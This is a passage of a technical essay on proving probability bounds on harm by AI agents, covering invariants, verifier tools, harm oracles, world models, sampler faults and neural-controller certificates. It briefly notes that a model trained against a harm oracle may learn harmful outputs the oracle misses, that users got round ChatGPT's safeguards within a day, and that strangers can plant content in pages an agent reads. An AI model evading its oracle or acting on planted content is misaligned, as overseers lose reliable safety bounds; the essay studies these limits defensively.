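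The union bound is much weaker here. If the operator stopped the agent after 100 rounds, adding up the risks would give 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, about 20 times the bound from Park induction. With no cap on the number of rounds, the sum grows without limit. Park induction gives a tighter bound because it also uses the agent's tendency to finish soon. Its general bound is h/(h + d). To keep the total probability of harm below one in a thousand with d = 0.2, an operator would need h to be at most about 0.0002 per round.

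A bound may still be true if its candidate fails the check. Suppose the candidate I assigns 0.005 to both the running state and the finished state. One round then gives 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.799 × 0.005 = 0.005995 in the running state. This is more than 0.005, so the check fails, even though 0.005 is a correct bound for both states. A stronger rule, k-induction, replaces the candidate with the smaller of I and Φ(I) in each state before checking again. Here this lowers the value in the finished state to 0, and the second check succeeds. Basgöze and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bound on expected cost fails the first check and passes the second. Each repetition of the step gives a stronger rule, but some true bounds fail however often it is repeated.

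In the agent loop, one number is enough for the running state because every round is alike. Usually, the candidate has to be a formula that depends on the state. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) gives a medical example in which a program treats a patient until the estimated probability of disease is at most q. The aim is to bound the probability of releasing a patient who is still sick. The invariant has two cases because patients who enter treatment leave with a probability of disease of at most q, while the probability stays the same for those who never enter. Finding such a formula takes insight into the program, but checking it takes only a single application of Φ.

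### Lower bounds

The mirrored condition, I ≤ Φ(I), does not prove that I is a lower bound. Suppose an agent continues with probability 1 in every round, so it never finishes and never causes harm. One round leaves the candidate c unchanged, so the condition becomes c ≤ c, which holds for every number. With c = 1, the mirrored rule would "prove" that this agent is certain to cause harm.

The mistake arises because every c is a fixed point for this agent, but the true value is the least one, 0. The upper-bound check is safe because any candidate that passes is at or above the least fixed point. A candidate that passes the mirrored check may also be above the least fixed point, and then it isn't a lower bound.

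Requiring the loop to end is not enough to fix the rule. Hark and colleagues give a loop that stops with probability 1/2 in each round and otherwise adds 1 to b, while k counts the rounds. The expected final value of b is b + 1, but the candidate b + 1 + 2^k passes the mirrored check. If k is 10 at the start, the rule would imply that b rises by at least 1,025 on average, when it actually rises by 1. The term 2^k doubles in each round, while the chance of reaching the next round halves. These effects cancel out in any single round, so the check does not detect the error.

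Hark and colleagues prove that the mirrored rule is sound if the loop's body always ends with probability 1, the functions involved are finite, and any one of three further conditions holds:

- From each starting state, there is a fixed limit on the number of rounds. (If the body itself contains loops, repeated application of Φ to the candidate must also stay finite.)
- The expected number of rounds is finite, the candidate equals f wherever the loop stops, Φ(I) is finite, and the expected change in the candidate during one round never exceeds some constant.
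- Both f and the candidate have a fixed upper limit, and the loop ends with probability 1.

These three conditions come from the optional stopping theorem, a result in probability theory about when a gambler can gain by choosing the moment to quit. The candidate b + 1 + 2^k fails all three, because the loop has no maximum length and the expected change in the candidate grows with k.

For probabilities of harm, the third condition is usually the most convenient. An indicator never exceeds 1, so we only need to show that the loop ends with probability 1. This holds for the agent with h ≤ 0.001 and d ≥ 0.2, because the chance that it is still running after n rounds is at most 0.8^n. If h and d are exactly 0.001 and 0.2, then c = 0.001/0.201 passes both checks and is the exact probability of harm. If we know only that h is at most 0.001, the best lower bound on harm is 0, because h might be 0.

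Lower bounds can also show that a system does its job, which an upper bound on harm cannot. With [status = finished] as the postexpectation and s as the candidate for the running state, the check is s ≤ 0.2 + 0.799s, so s can be as high as 0.2/0.201, about 0.995. The agent therefore finishes without harm at least 99.5% of the time.

Hark and colleagues proved their rule for loops without worst-case or controllable choices, and Batz and colleagues later extended it to loops with them. One of Batz and colleagues' examples is the game of Nim, in which players take turns removing one, two or three tokens and whoever removes the last one loses. They use an invariant to prove that, for any number of tokens, a player who chooses well can win with probability at least 2/3 against an opponent who moves at random.

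### Completeness and undecidability

Two theoretical results limit what anyone can expect from such proofs, one encouraging and the other not.

A tool can only handle functions that it can write down, and the preexpectation of a loop may be complicated even when f is simple. For example, the probability that a program halts can be an irrational number, such as the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Batz and colleagues define a formal language for functions on program states and prove that whenever f is expressible in it, so is the preexpectation of f for any program in pGCL, including programs with loops. To prove that g is a lower bound, one can therefore construct the formula h for the preexpectation and check that g ≤ h. This property is called relative completeness, because the method can prove every true bound expressible in the language provided that someone can prove the final inequality.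 The standard logic for ordinary programs has the same limitation.

The theorem means that a lack of notation never prevents a true bound from being proved. But it doesn't supply a usable invariant. The construction encodes whole runs of the program as single numbers, and the resulting inequality may be no easier to prove than the original claim.

No algorithm can decide, for every program and every bound, whether the bound holds. Basgöze and colleagues cite this undecidability as the reason their proof rules must be incomplete. Even deciding whether a probabilistic program halts with probability 1 is provably harder than the halting problem for ordinary programs, which is already undecidable.

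But refuting a false upper bound is easier than proving a true one. Computing 0, Φ(0), Φ(Φ(0)) and so on will eventually produce a value above any false bound, but if the bound is true, the computation may go on forever without confirming it. For the agent loop, the values approach 0.004975 without ever reaching it, so computing them can refute a bound of 0.004 after finitely many steps but can never prove a bound of 0.005, which requires an invariant.

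Schröer and colleagues note that when the program and the bounds involve only linear arithmetic, checking with Park induction, k-induction or a fixed number of unrolled rounds is decidable, so the checker can always return a definite answer. The agent loop meets this condition. A language model with a maximum response length is a finite program, so undecidability doesn't apply to it, and the obstacle is instead the number of possible texts.

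### How far the tools reach

Caesar is an open-source verifier that automates the calculus. Schröer and colleagues describe its state after five years of development. A user writes the program, the postexpectation, the claimed bound and an invariant for each loop. Caesar turns these into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that searches for values to make a formula true). Caesar then returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". It also warns about unsound combinations of rules, such as the mirrored rule for lower bounds. For programs with finitely many states, it can instead pass the problem to the model checker Storm, which needs no invariants.

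Their main example is a protocol that sends n packets over a noisy channel. Each attempt fails with probability 0.01, and the sender gives up after t failed attempts at the same packet. The claimed upper bound on the probability of giving up is

1 − (1 − 0.01^t)^n

With three attempts per packet and 1,000 packets, the bound is about 0.001. Because it is a formula in t and n, a single proof covers files of every size, while a model checker would normally have to treat each size separately. Proofs of this kind can also show how reliable the parts need to be. In *Quantitative Separation Logic*, Batz and colleagues analyse a procedure that deletes a tree of n items from memory but fails at each item with probability p. It deletes the whole tree with probability at least (1 − p)^n. For this bound to guarantee a 0.9 probability of deleting 100 items, p must be below about 0.00105.

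Schröer and colleagues report that verification is almost instant on most of their test cases. They give no new timings, because the field has no stable set of benchmarks and performance depends heavily on the program and the proof rule. Caesar's speed on its own examples is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a large agent.

The main bottleneck is the size of the formulas. Basgöze and colleagues illustrate it with a program that walks through a list of N numbers and, for each positive one, tosses a coin to decide whether to reset a variable x to 0. Writing out the expected final value of x for every combination of positive and non-positive numbers takes 2^N cases, or about a million for a list of 20. But the value depends only on how many numbers are positive. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests in which different paths can share the same continuation. Paths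 with the same count of positive numbers so far can therefore be merged, and the diagram grows only with the square of N.

Their tool, DDSolve, works on such diagrams throughout and uses an SMT solver to prune branches that no state can reach. In one example, pruning reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. DDSolve can handle a network protocol with up to 25 participants, compared with 5 for Caesar, and several array programs with hundreds of entries, compared with 5 for Caesar.

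DDSolve isn't always faster. Caesar solved all but eight of its original benchmarks within 0.1 seconds, less time than DDSolve needs to start. Of the other eight, DDSolve was faster on four and Caesar on two. DDSolve also did badly on an array program where pruning failed, and pruning often took too much computation when the formulas multiplied variables together. Its advantage appears as the problems grow. It solved over twenty more benchmarks with four or more processor threads than with one. With enough threads, it also clearly beat Storm on two of the three families of finite-state programs.

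These sizes are large enough for an agent's control logic, such as how often it retries, when it asks for approval and what happens after a tool fails. If each call to the model is represented as a choice with a few outcomes, it may be possible to prove a bound for a program with a few dozen parts. The network itself can't be analyzed this way, because DDSolve accepts only fixed fractions as probabilities.

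Caesar has no built-in statement for continuous random choices, which controllers make when they sample a steering angle or a force. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (2025) works around this by dividing the range of a continuous variable into small intervals and taking the highest or lowest value in each, which gives a sound upper or lower bound. Schröer and colleagues still expect continuous sampling to be an obstacle to using Caesar on machine-learning software.

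A further extension handles several objectives at once. Suppose a program can set the pair (x, y) to either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The ordinary calculus, applied to each variable separately, gives a maximum of 1 for each, although no policy achieves both. Verscht and colleagues' calculus instead gives the set of all pairs of expected values that a policy can achieve or come arbitrarily close to. At each open choice, their rule adds all mixtures of the available options, so here the set includes (0.5, 0.5), which a fair coin toss achieves. The calculus has loop rules for both upper and lower bounds, though like the ordinary calculus it generally needs suitable invariants for loops. They demonstrate it on two case studies. An agent's designer could use it to check whether a required success rate is compatible with a required safety level before looking for a policy that meets both.

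### Finding invariants automatically

Since checking an invariant is much easier than finding one, the search is a natural task for AI. If a sound checker tests every suggestion, a wrong one wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, so nobody has to trust the model that made it.

Researchers have mostly tried this on ordinary programs without random choices. In that setting, an invariant is a condition that holds before and after every round of a loop. *Quokka* (2025) points out that correct invariants are easy to generate, because any condition that is always true qualifies, but that it is hard to find one strong enough to prove the desired claim. It therefore tests whether each suggestion from a language model helps to prove the target claim, on a benchmark of 866 instances. Probability bounds can also be correct but too weak to be useful. In the agent loop, c = 1 passes the check,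 since 0.001 + 0.799 is less than 1, but it proves only that the probability of harm is at most 100%.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) adds a way to learn from failed attempts. When an invariant fails, the system, LORIS, prompts the model to explain step by step why the invariant should have worked. A language model then translates each step into a logical implication, and an automatic checker looks for the first invalid one, which becomes feedback for the next attempt. The main test set contains 460 C programs, and a second set has 50 more.

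Most existing automatic methods for probabilistic programs don't use language models. One example is *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures* (2026), which, according to RWTH Aachen's *Two Papers at LAFI 2026*, aims to analyze loops with discrete random choices exactly and automatically when the distribution of starting states is known. In their May 2026 paper, Schröer and colleagues list using language models to find invariants as future work for Caesar. Caesar can already check an invariant suggested by a model the same way it checks one suggested by a person.

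Language models have already contributed to the theory behind the tools. Verscht and colleagues worked with one to formalize their calculus, and the proof checker Lean verified all their theorems. The process uncovered subtle edge cases.

### Where the 0.001 came from

In the agent example, the calculus proved that if each round causes harm with probability at most 0.001 and ends the run with probability at least 0.2, then the total probability of harm is at most 0.005. These two premises are the main assumption. They came from outside the calculus, and better invariants would not remove the need for them. The program text gives the probability p for a coin toss, but for an agent p summarises everything the network might write in one round.

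The bound h/(h + d) is sensitive to both numbers. It rises to 4.8% if either the probability of harm per round is really 0.01 or the agent finishes with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2. As with the union bound, the premises must hold in every round after any history, so an average over typical rounds is not enough.

The bound on the whole run is also no more certain than its premises. If 0.2 is sound but 0.001 is a confidence bound that is wrong with probability at most 5%, then 0.005 is a confidence bound with the same error probability. If 0.001 is only an estimate, 0.005 is not a guaranteed bound. The number for each call to the network has to come from another method, such as random sampling, a search through the most likely responses or an analysis of the network's weights.

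## What the proof must replace with a model or an assumption

The agent proof substituted the number 0.001 for everything the network might write in one round. Proofs about deployed systems also need substitutes for harm, the environment and its users, the prompts, and the software that samples the tokens. An upper bound on harm applies to the real system only if each substitute is at least as dangerous as the thing it replaces.

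### The network

The simplest substitute for a network call is an assumed limit, such as the agent's 0.001 per round. If the real rate is higher, the proved bound may be too low, and only counting harms in operation can reveal this. If the real rate were twice the limit, it would take several thousand rounds to distinguish the excess from chance. With a limit of one in a million, it would take several million.

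A table of probabilities is more detailed. Suppose an agent behaves differently once one of its tools has failed (the numbers are invented):

| Situation | Harm | Finish | Tool fails | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools working | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5999 |
| Tool failed | 0.001 | 0.2 | – | 0.799 |

An agent that starts with working tools eventually causes harm with probability 0.15%. If it starts with a failed tool, the figure is 0.50%.

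A real agent can be in far more than two situations, so a model has to merge some of them. A sound abstraction merges situations but keeps the full range of their probabilities. Here, the merged state's harm probability can range from 0.0001 to 0.001, and its finish probability from 0.2 to 0.3. The earlier agent loop had the same worst-case limits, so its bound of 0.50% holds here too. The bound is valid because the merged model allows everything the real agent can do, but it is loose, at more than three times the true figure for an agent that starts with working tools.

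A fitted model replaces the range with an average from past runs. If all past runs started with working tools, the average round has a harm probability of about 0.0004 and a finish probability of about 0.267. These averages give a 0.15% probability of harm over a run, which is exactly right for those runs. If an outage then makes every run start with a failed tool, the real probability rises to 0.50%, but the fitted model still gives 0.15%. Averages from a finite log would also contain sampling error in either direction. Markov chains learned from agent traces are fitted models, whereas interval models of controllers can be sound abstractions.

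*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks models of the world by how much safety they would provide. It places a trained black-box simulator near the bottom and a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical laws near the top. The hard part is showing that the model's probability ranges contain the true probabilities. This is a mathematical problem, though possibly an enormous one, if the thing being modeled is a piece of code or a network with known weights. Checking the ranges for a road or a crowd of users requires observation, and no finite set of observations can settle the question with certainty.

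### Harm

The harm oracle in the verifier *BEAVER* can be any deterministic procedure that reads only the finished response, such as a code analyser or another language model run deterministically. Some such stand-in for harm itself is unavoidable, because harmfulness has no complete formal definition and no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure.

False alarms do not endanger an upper bound. If the oracle flags every harmful output and some harmless ones too, the probability of harm is at most the probability of a flag. Misses do endanger it:

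P(harm) ≤ P(flagged) + P(harmful but not flagged)

Suppose a proof shows that the oracle flags at most one output in a million, but it misses harmful outputs that make up as much as 1% of all outputs. The true rate of harmful outputs could then be as high as 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%. Tightening the proven bound to one in a billion would leave the total at about 1%.

"Misses 1%" can also mean that the oracle misses 1% of the *harmful* outputs. It then catches the other 99%, so the true probability of harm is at most 0.000001/0.99, barely more than one in a million. This bound is far better, but the miss rate must hold for the harmful outputs that this system produces. That rate changes when someone uses the oracle to improve the system. Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the oracle catches 99% of them. A filter that blocks every flagged response cuts harm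 to about one in a million. All the remaining harmful responses are misses, so the miss rate is now 100%. The probability of a flagged output is 0, and dividing it by 0.99 would wrongly give a zero probability of harm.

Training a model to avoid the oracle's flags can be worse than filtering, because the model may learn to produce harmful outputs that the oracle doesn't flag. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target.

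Finding the harms an oracle misses requires examining unflagged outputs. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen ones and find no harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm among them is about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million outputs with no harm found, and reviewers make mistakes too. It may be easier to choose an oracle that flags too much rather than too little. For example, an oracle for a coding agent could flag every command that deletes a file, whether or not the deletion matters. It would penalize some useful work but miss fewer harmful deletions.

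An oracle whose only input is the response cannot account for the response's consequences. The same dose of medicine, for example, may be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. A bound on consequences therefore needs a model of the world outside the AI system.

### The environment and its users

People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for every one of them. The bound is then valid as long as the person's real behaviour is in the set. A set of everything a person might do meets this condition, but the bound would be close to 1, because almost any output could lead to harm if the reader reacted badly enough. A smaller set gives a more useful bound but may leave out what people actually do.

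Deployment can also change people's behaviour. A self-driving car's good record over a million test miles would understate the danger if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars as they got used to them.

A guarantee should account for the chance that the model is wrong. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. A policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model then does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, even a proof of zero harm in the model leaves up to a 2% chance of harm over 200 steps. The value of ε is usually based on someone's judgement.

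A monitor can detect some failures of the model while the system runs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a service robot that checks on people in their rooms and brings them water. Engineers certify it for a stated range of conditions, its operational design domain. Before acting, the robot compares its sensor readings with that range, so it might skip a room where a clinical procedure is under way or slow down in a dim corridor. Outside the range, every guarantee that depends on it lapses, and the robot falls back on a restricted plan or a human takes over. The monitor can react only to what the sensors measure, and Bensalem and colleagues list gradual drift from the certified conditions as an open problem.

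### The prompts

A bound that covers a stated set of prompts does not apply to prompts outside it. Software can often check whether a prompt is in the set before the model runs, for example by matching it against a template, and refuse it if it is not.

A bound on the average over a distribution of prompts is harder to monitor, because no single prompt can show that the distribution has changed. The assumed distribution is also likely to understate the harm, since attackers look for prompts with an unusually high probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation.

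An agent's prompt also includes the web pages, emails and tool outputs it reads. If strangers can write any of these, a worst-case bound has to cover whatever they might write.

### The sampler

Even a correct analysis of the network may describe a distribution that the deployed software does not sample from. For example, BEAVER analyses the model's raw distribution at temperature 1. Someone who serves the model at another temperature knows about that difference, but other differences are accidental.

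One cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order may depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most probable token.

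A proof can allow for small rounding errors. At temperature 1, if rounding changes each token's score by at most η, it changes the token's probability by a factor of at most e^(2η), and the probability of an L-token response by a factor of at most e^(2ηL). With η = 0.01 and 100 tokens, the factor is about 7.4, so a bound of one in a million becomes about 7.4 in a million. The argument fails under truncation, because a tiny change in score can move a token across the cut-off and make its probability positive instead of zero.

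Software bugs have no such limit. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that prevented the software from sampling the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters.

To detect such faults, Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and a checker use the same random seed. The checker computes which token it would have drawn at each position and measures how far the provider's token is from that one. When both run the same configuration, over 98% of tokens match exactly. They tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. Within 300 tokens, the method reliably detected a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes, such as compressing the model's stored working data.

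Two small faults were hard to detect in the largest model when the checker had to tolerate differences between types of hardware. One was a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The other was a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and picked one of the top two tokens at random. Either could break a tight bound. If the top token has nearly all the probability and the second is a harmful token with a probability of one in a million, the higher temperature makes the harmful token about 3.5 times more likely. The bug makes it about 5,000 times more likely, with a probability of about 0.005. Matching the hardware, or giving more weight to rare large deviations, made both faults detectable again.

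A second cause is speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A cheap method guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one forward pass. In the simplest version, the software accepts a guessed token d with its true probability p(d), and otherwise draws from the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Another token x then appears with probability

(1 − p(d)) × p(x)/(1 − p(d)) = p(x)

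so the distribution is unchanged. But servers often adjust the probabilities before sampling, for instance to ban certain words, and these adjustments may depend on the text so far. The equation holds only if each adjustment uses the text that ordinary decoding would have had at that point.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*, found two ways in which real software broke this condition. In llama-cpp-python, the adjustment could read guessed tokens that the model had not yet accepted. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, some adjustments retained information about guesses that the model later rejected. The main tests used tiny random networks, with 200,000 draws with speculation and 200,000 without. In one test, which used a filter that allowed different tokens at odd and even positions, llama-cpp-python produced a forbidden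 token in about 12% of draws with speculation and in none without it.

They also tested a trained model with 135 million parameters on one prompt they had selected in a pilot study. The first token fell in a chosen set in 80% of ordinary responses but only 14% of speculative ones. The 95% lower confidence bound on the gap was 60 percentage points. Plain sampling without adjustments passed their tests in both libraries. They chose settings where they suspected faults, so the results do not show how common such faults are.

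Ding and colleagues' method detected known defects in an older release of vLLM, another serving program. When checking guessed tokens, that release ignored some settings, including the list of banned words. A proof that a banned word has probability zero would have been false for that release, even with a perfect analysis of the network and the ban.

### The dispute over world models

The main disagreement about proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" is whether these substitutes can be good enough. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take the most ambitious position in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control an AI system far more capable than people, because no amount of intelligence lets it do what is provably impossible. In their proposal, secure hardware would not run a program or carry out an action without a valid safety proof.

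Their plan would generally avoid deploying neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. They expect powerful programs with such proofs to generally be ordinary code instead, which AI would write or extract from a trained network. The proofs would still need a model of the physical world. Their list of unsolved problems includes bounding the error when a formal model approximates a physical system, and proving that undesirable outcomes of probabilistic programs stay below stated probabilities.

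Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as one with a specification of acceptable effects, a world model, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee relative to that model. The guarantee may be a proof, a sound bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges to an upper bound with more computation.

Advocates of such proofs answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make them true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an upper bound on harm must cover every way things could go wrong, whereas a plan needs only one way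 to succeed.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to bound harm without knowing which world model is right. They start with a collection of theories and update the probability of each as data arrive. For a proposed action, they pick the theory with the largest product

(probability of the theory) × (probability of harm under it)

and use that theory's harm probability as the bound. Suppose three theories have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and give harm probabilities of 0.0001, 0.02 and 0.5. The products are 0.00009, 0.0018 and 0.005, so the third theory wins and the bound is 0.5. A safety filter would probably block the action, although the theory behind the bound has only a 1% chance of being right.

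By construction, the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's. Once there is enough data, the true theory is also the most probable one, so the chosen theory's product can be this large only if its harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's.

With independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove that this point eventually arrives, but not when. Before then, the bound can fail. If the third theory is true but has a probability of only 0.001 so far, its product is 0.0005, so the method selects the second theory and gives a bound of 0.02 when the real probability of harm is 0.5. The method also assumes that the collection contains the true theory from the start, which is a weaker assumption than that one particular model is true.

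Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the whole approach fails at the world model. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander used formal verification to show that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they had no proof that the lander would land. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

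Dickson's other main example is a machine that makes DNA. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people would mean simulating the some 36 trillion cells in a human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

These examples count heavily against broad claims such as "this sequence is harmless", but less against narrow ones. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list needs no model of the human body, but the list then serves as the harm oracle, and the check misses any dangerous sequence that is not on it. Dickson also says that most supporters hope to prove failure rates of zero, although Dalrymple and colleagues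 explicitly accept bounds on probability.

Nora Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann sees the approach as useful for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. One reader asked how anyone could build a sound abstraction of human psychology. Another dismissed the idea that sound models could be tight enough to be useful, and someone replied in defence of the plan's software security component. Software is the easiest case for the proposal, because a program's text already defines most of its behaviour.

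Safeguarded AI, the largest practical effort, has moved in that direction too. It is a £59 million programme of ARIA, a British public research agency, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme stopped its machine-learning track because Dalrymple expected general AI models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that it dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its applications mainly to cybersecurity.

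ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, not because of a failure to model the physical world, so the change does not prove Dickson right. But it means fewer tests of the claim Dickson disputes. The first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing.

### What cheaper proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would make proofs much easier to find. Their best example then was a system that could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection. In 2026, AI systems proved famous open conjectures, in several cases with proofs that a computer checked line by line. Finding an invariant for a large agent program, or a proof that a complicated abstraction is sound, is the same kind of search.

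Some of the substitutes could become unnecessary if proofs took less work. The rule that speculative decoding must follow is a precise statement about code, and Ding and colleagues have proved that software which obeys it leaves the distribution unchanged. An AI could try to prove that a particular serving program obeys the rule. If it succeeded, the only remaining assumptions about the sampler would concern the hardware and the rounding.

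A proof checker cannot verify that the agent's real rate of harm is at most 0.001 per round. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. AI can help by proposing models, looking for cases that an oracle misses and watching for conditions that a model left out. Checking whether the model fits the deployed system still requires evidence from that system.

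## Certifying neural controllers whose environment is known

Formal methods already prove bounds for neural networks in one setting: a small network controls a system whose random behaviour follows known equations. The system may be a pendulum, a warehouse robot or a simplified aircraft, and its state is usually two or three numbers, such as an angle and a speed. At each step the network turns the state into an action, and a fixed function f gives the next state:

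next state = f(state, action, noise)

The engineer knows f and the distribution of the noise, so the proof does not rely on probabilities estimated from past runs. But the state is continuous, so a model checker cannot list all the states.

In most of this work, the controller is deterministic and all the randomness comes from the noise. The theory also covers stochastic policies, because the expectation can be taken over both the sampled action and the noise.

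### Supermartingale certificates

A supermartingale certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 on every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of V after one step is at most its current value.

If such a function exists, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a starting state x is at most V(x). To see why, run the system for n steps, but freeze it if it enters an unsafe state. By the third condition, the expected value of V at the end is at most V(x). In runs that became unsafe, V is at least 1 at the end, and in all other runs it is at least 0. Therefore

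P(unsafe within n steps) ≤ E[V at the end] ≤ V(x)

Since V(x) does not depend on n, the bound holds however long the system runs. The third condition is the same inequality as in Park induction, applied to a physical system instead of a program.

Take a random walk on the whole numbers that goes up by 1 with probability 0.3 and down by 1 with probability 0.7. It starts at 0, and 10 is unsafe. Let V(x) = (7/3)^(x−10), which is always positive and equals 1 at 10. A step up multiplies V by 7/3 and a step down multiplies it by 3/7, so the expected value after one step is

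(0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7) × V(x) = (0.7 + 0.3) × V(x) = V(x)

All three conditions hold, so the probability of ever reaching 10 is at most V(0) = (3/7)^10, or about 0.0002. In this case the bound is also the exact probability.

A cruder function can give a weaker but still sound bound. Replacing 7/3 with 2 makes the factor in brackets 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.95, so V passes the check and gives a bound of 2^(−10), about 0.001. Replacing it with 3 makes the factor about 1.13, so V fails the check and gives no bound.

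The bound is sensitive to errors in the dynamics. If the walk actually goes up with probability 0.35, it reaches 10 with probability 0.002, ten times the bound. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) deals with probabilities known only to lie within a range. It treats each unknown quantity as an extra state variable that never changes, so one certificate has to pass for every value in the range. For a walk that goes up with probability at most 0.35, the function (13/7)^(x−10) passes for every allowed probability and gives the correct worst case of 0.002. The paper's algorithms handle systems described by polynomials and were tested on random walks. However, every unknown quantity adds a dimension to the problem.

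Some systems are safe only for a limited time. A fair random walk eventually reaches 10 with probability 1, so no certificate can give a useful bound for all time. For a run of H steps, we can relax the third condition and let V rise by up to β per step in expectation. The same argument then gives

P(unsafe within H steps) ≤ V(x) + Hβ

Suppose the walk is fair and both 10 and −10 are unsafe. The function V(x) = x²/100 equals 1 at both points, and its expected rise per step is exactly 1/100. Starting from 0, the walk therefore becomes unsafe within 20 steps with probability at most 20%, and the true probability is 5.3%.

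*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) proves the corresponding rule for lower bounds on success, in which each step subtracts β. It also allows a different function at every step, which gives tighter bounds but in the worst case multiplies the computation by (H + 1)³, which is over 9,000 for 20 steps.

### Training and checking a certificate

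Writing V by hand is impractical for a pendulum under neural control, so recent methods train a second neural network as V. Most certify a reach-avoid requirement, meaning that with probability at least ρ, the system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state. For this requirement, V must fall on average by at least some fixed amount per step until the system reaches the target. Since V cannot fall below 0, the system cannot run forever without reaching the target.

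These papers also scale V differently, so that it is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on unsafe states. The probability of failure is at most the ratio of the first bound to the second, which is 1 − ρ, so the choice of scale doesn't affect the guarantee.

The usual procedure is a learner-verifier loop, which Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues applied to reach-avoid requirements in 2023. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use this version:

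1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a controller, with no guarantees.
2. The learner trains the certificate network on randomly chosen states, with a loss that is positive wherever V violates a condition. It adjusts the controller at the same time.
3. The verifier divides the whole state space into cells and checks the conditions on each cell.
4. If a condition fails outright at some state, the verifier returns that state to the learner as a counterexample. If the check is merely inconclusive, the verifier splits the cell and tries again.
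5. The loop repeats until every cell passes or the time runs out.

The proof comes entirely from the third step, not from success at the training states. This step uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change, to cover infinitely many states with finitely many calculations. Suppose V falls by 0.05 in expectation at the centre of a cell, and this expected fall changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. V then falls in expectation at every state within 0.005 of the centre, so a cell of that size passes. To handle the noise, the verifier similarly divides the possible noise values into cells, takes an upper bound on V in each, and weights each bound by the probability of its cell.

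The learner changes the controller too, so the guarantee applies to the final controller, which may behave differently from the original. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive, and the controller may still be safe.

High probabilities make the check much harder. To certify success with probability 99.9999%, V has to be a million times larger on unsafe states than at the start. This gives V a huge Lipschitz constant, so the verifier needs tiny cells. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise by about 14. In their example, with a success probability of 99.99%, this allows cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension, so a two-dimensional system needs over 3,600 times fewer cells.

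They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants. The standard method multiplies the most that each layer can stretch its input, which can overestimate the constant because the next layer may hardly stretch the inputs that the previous layer stretched most. In a toy network with two inputs, their method lowers the constant from 10 to 4.

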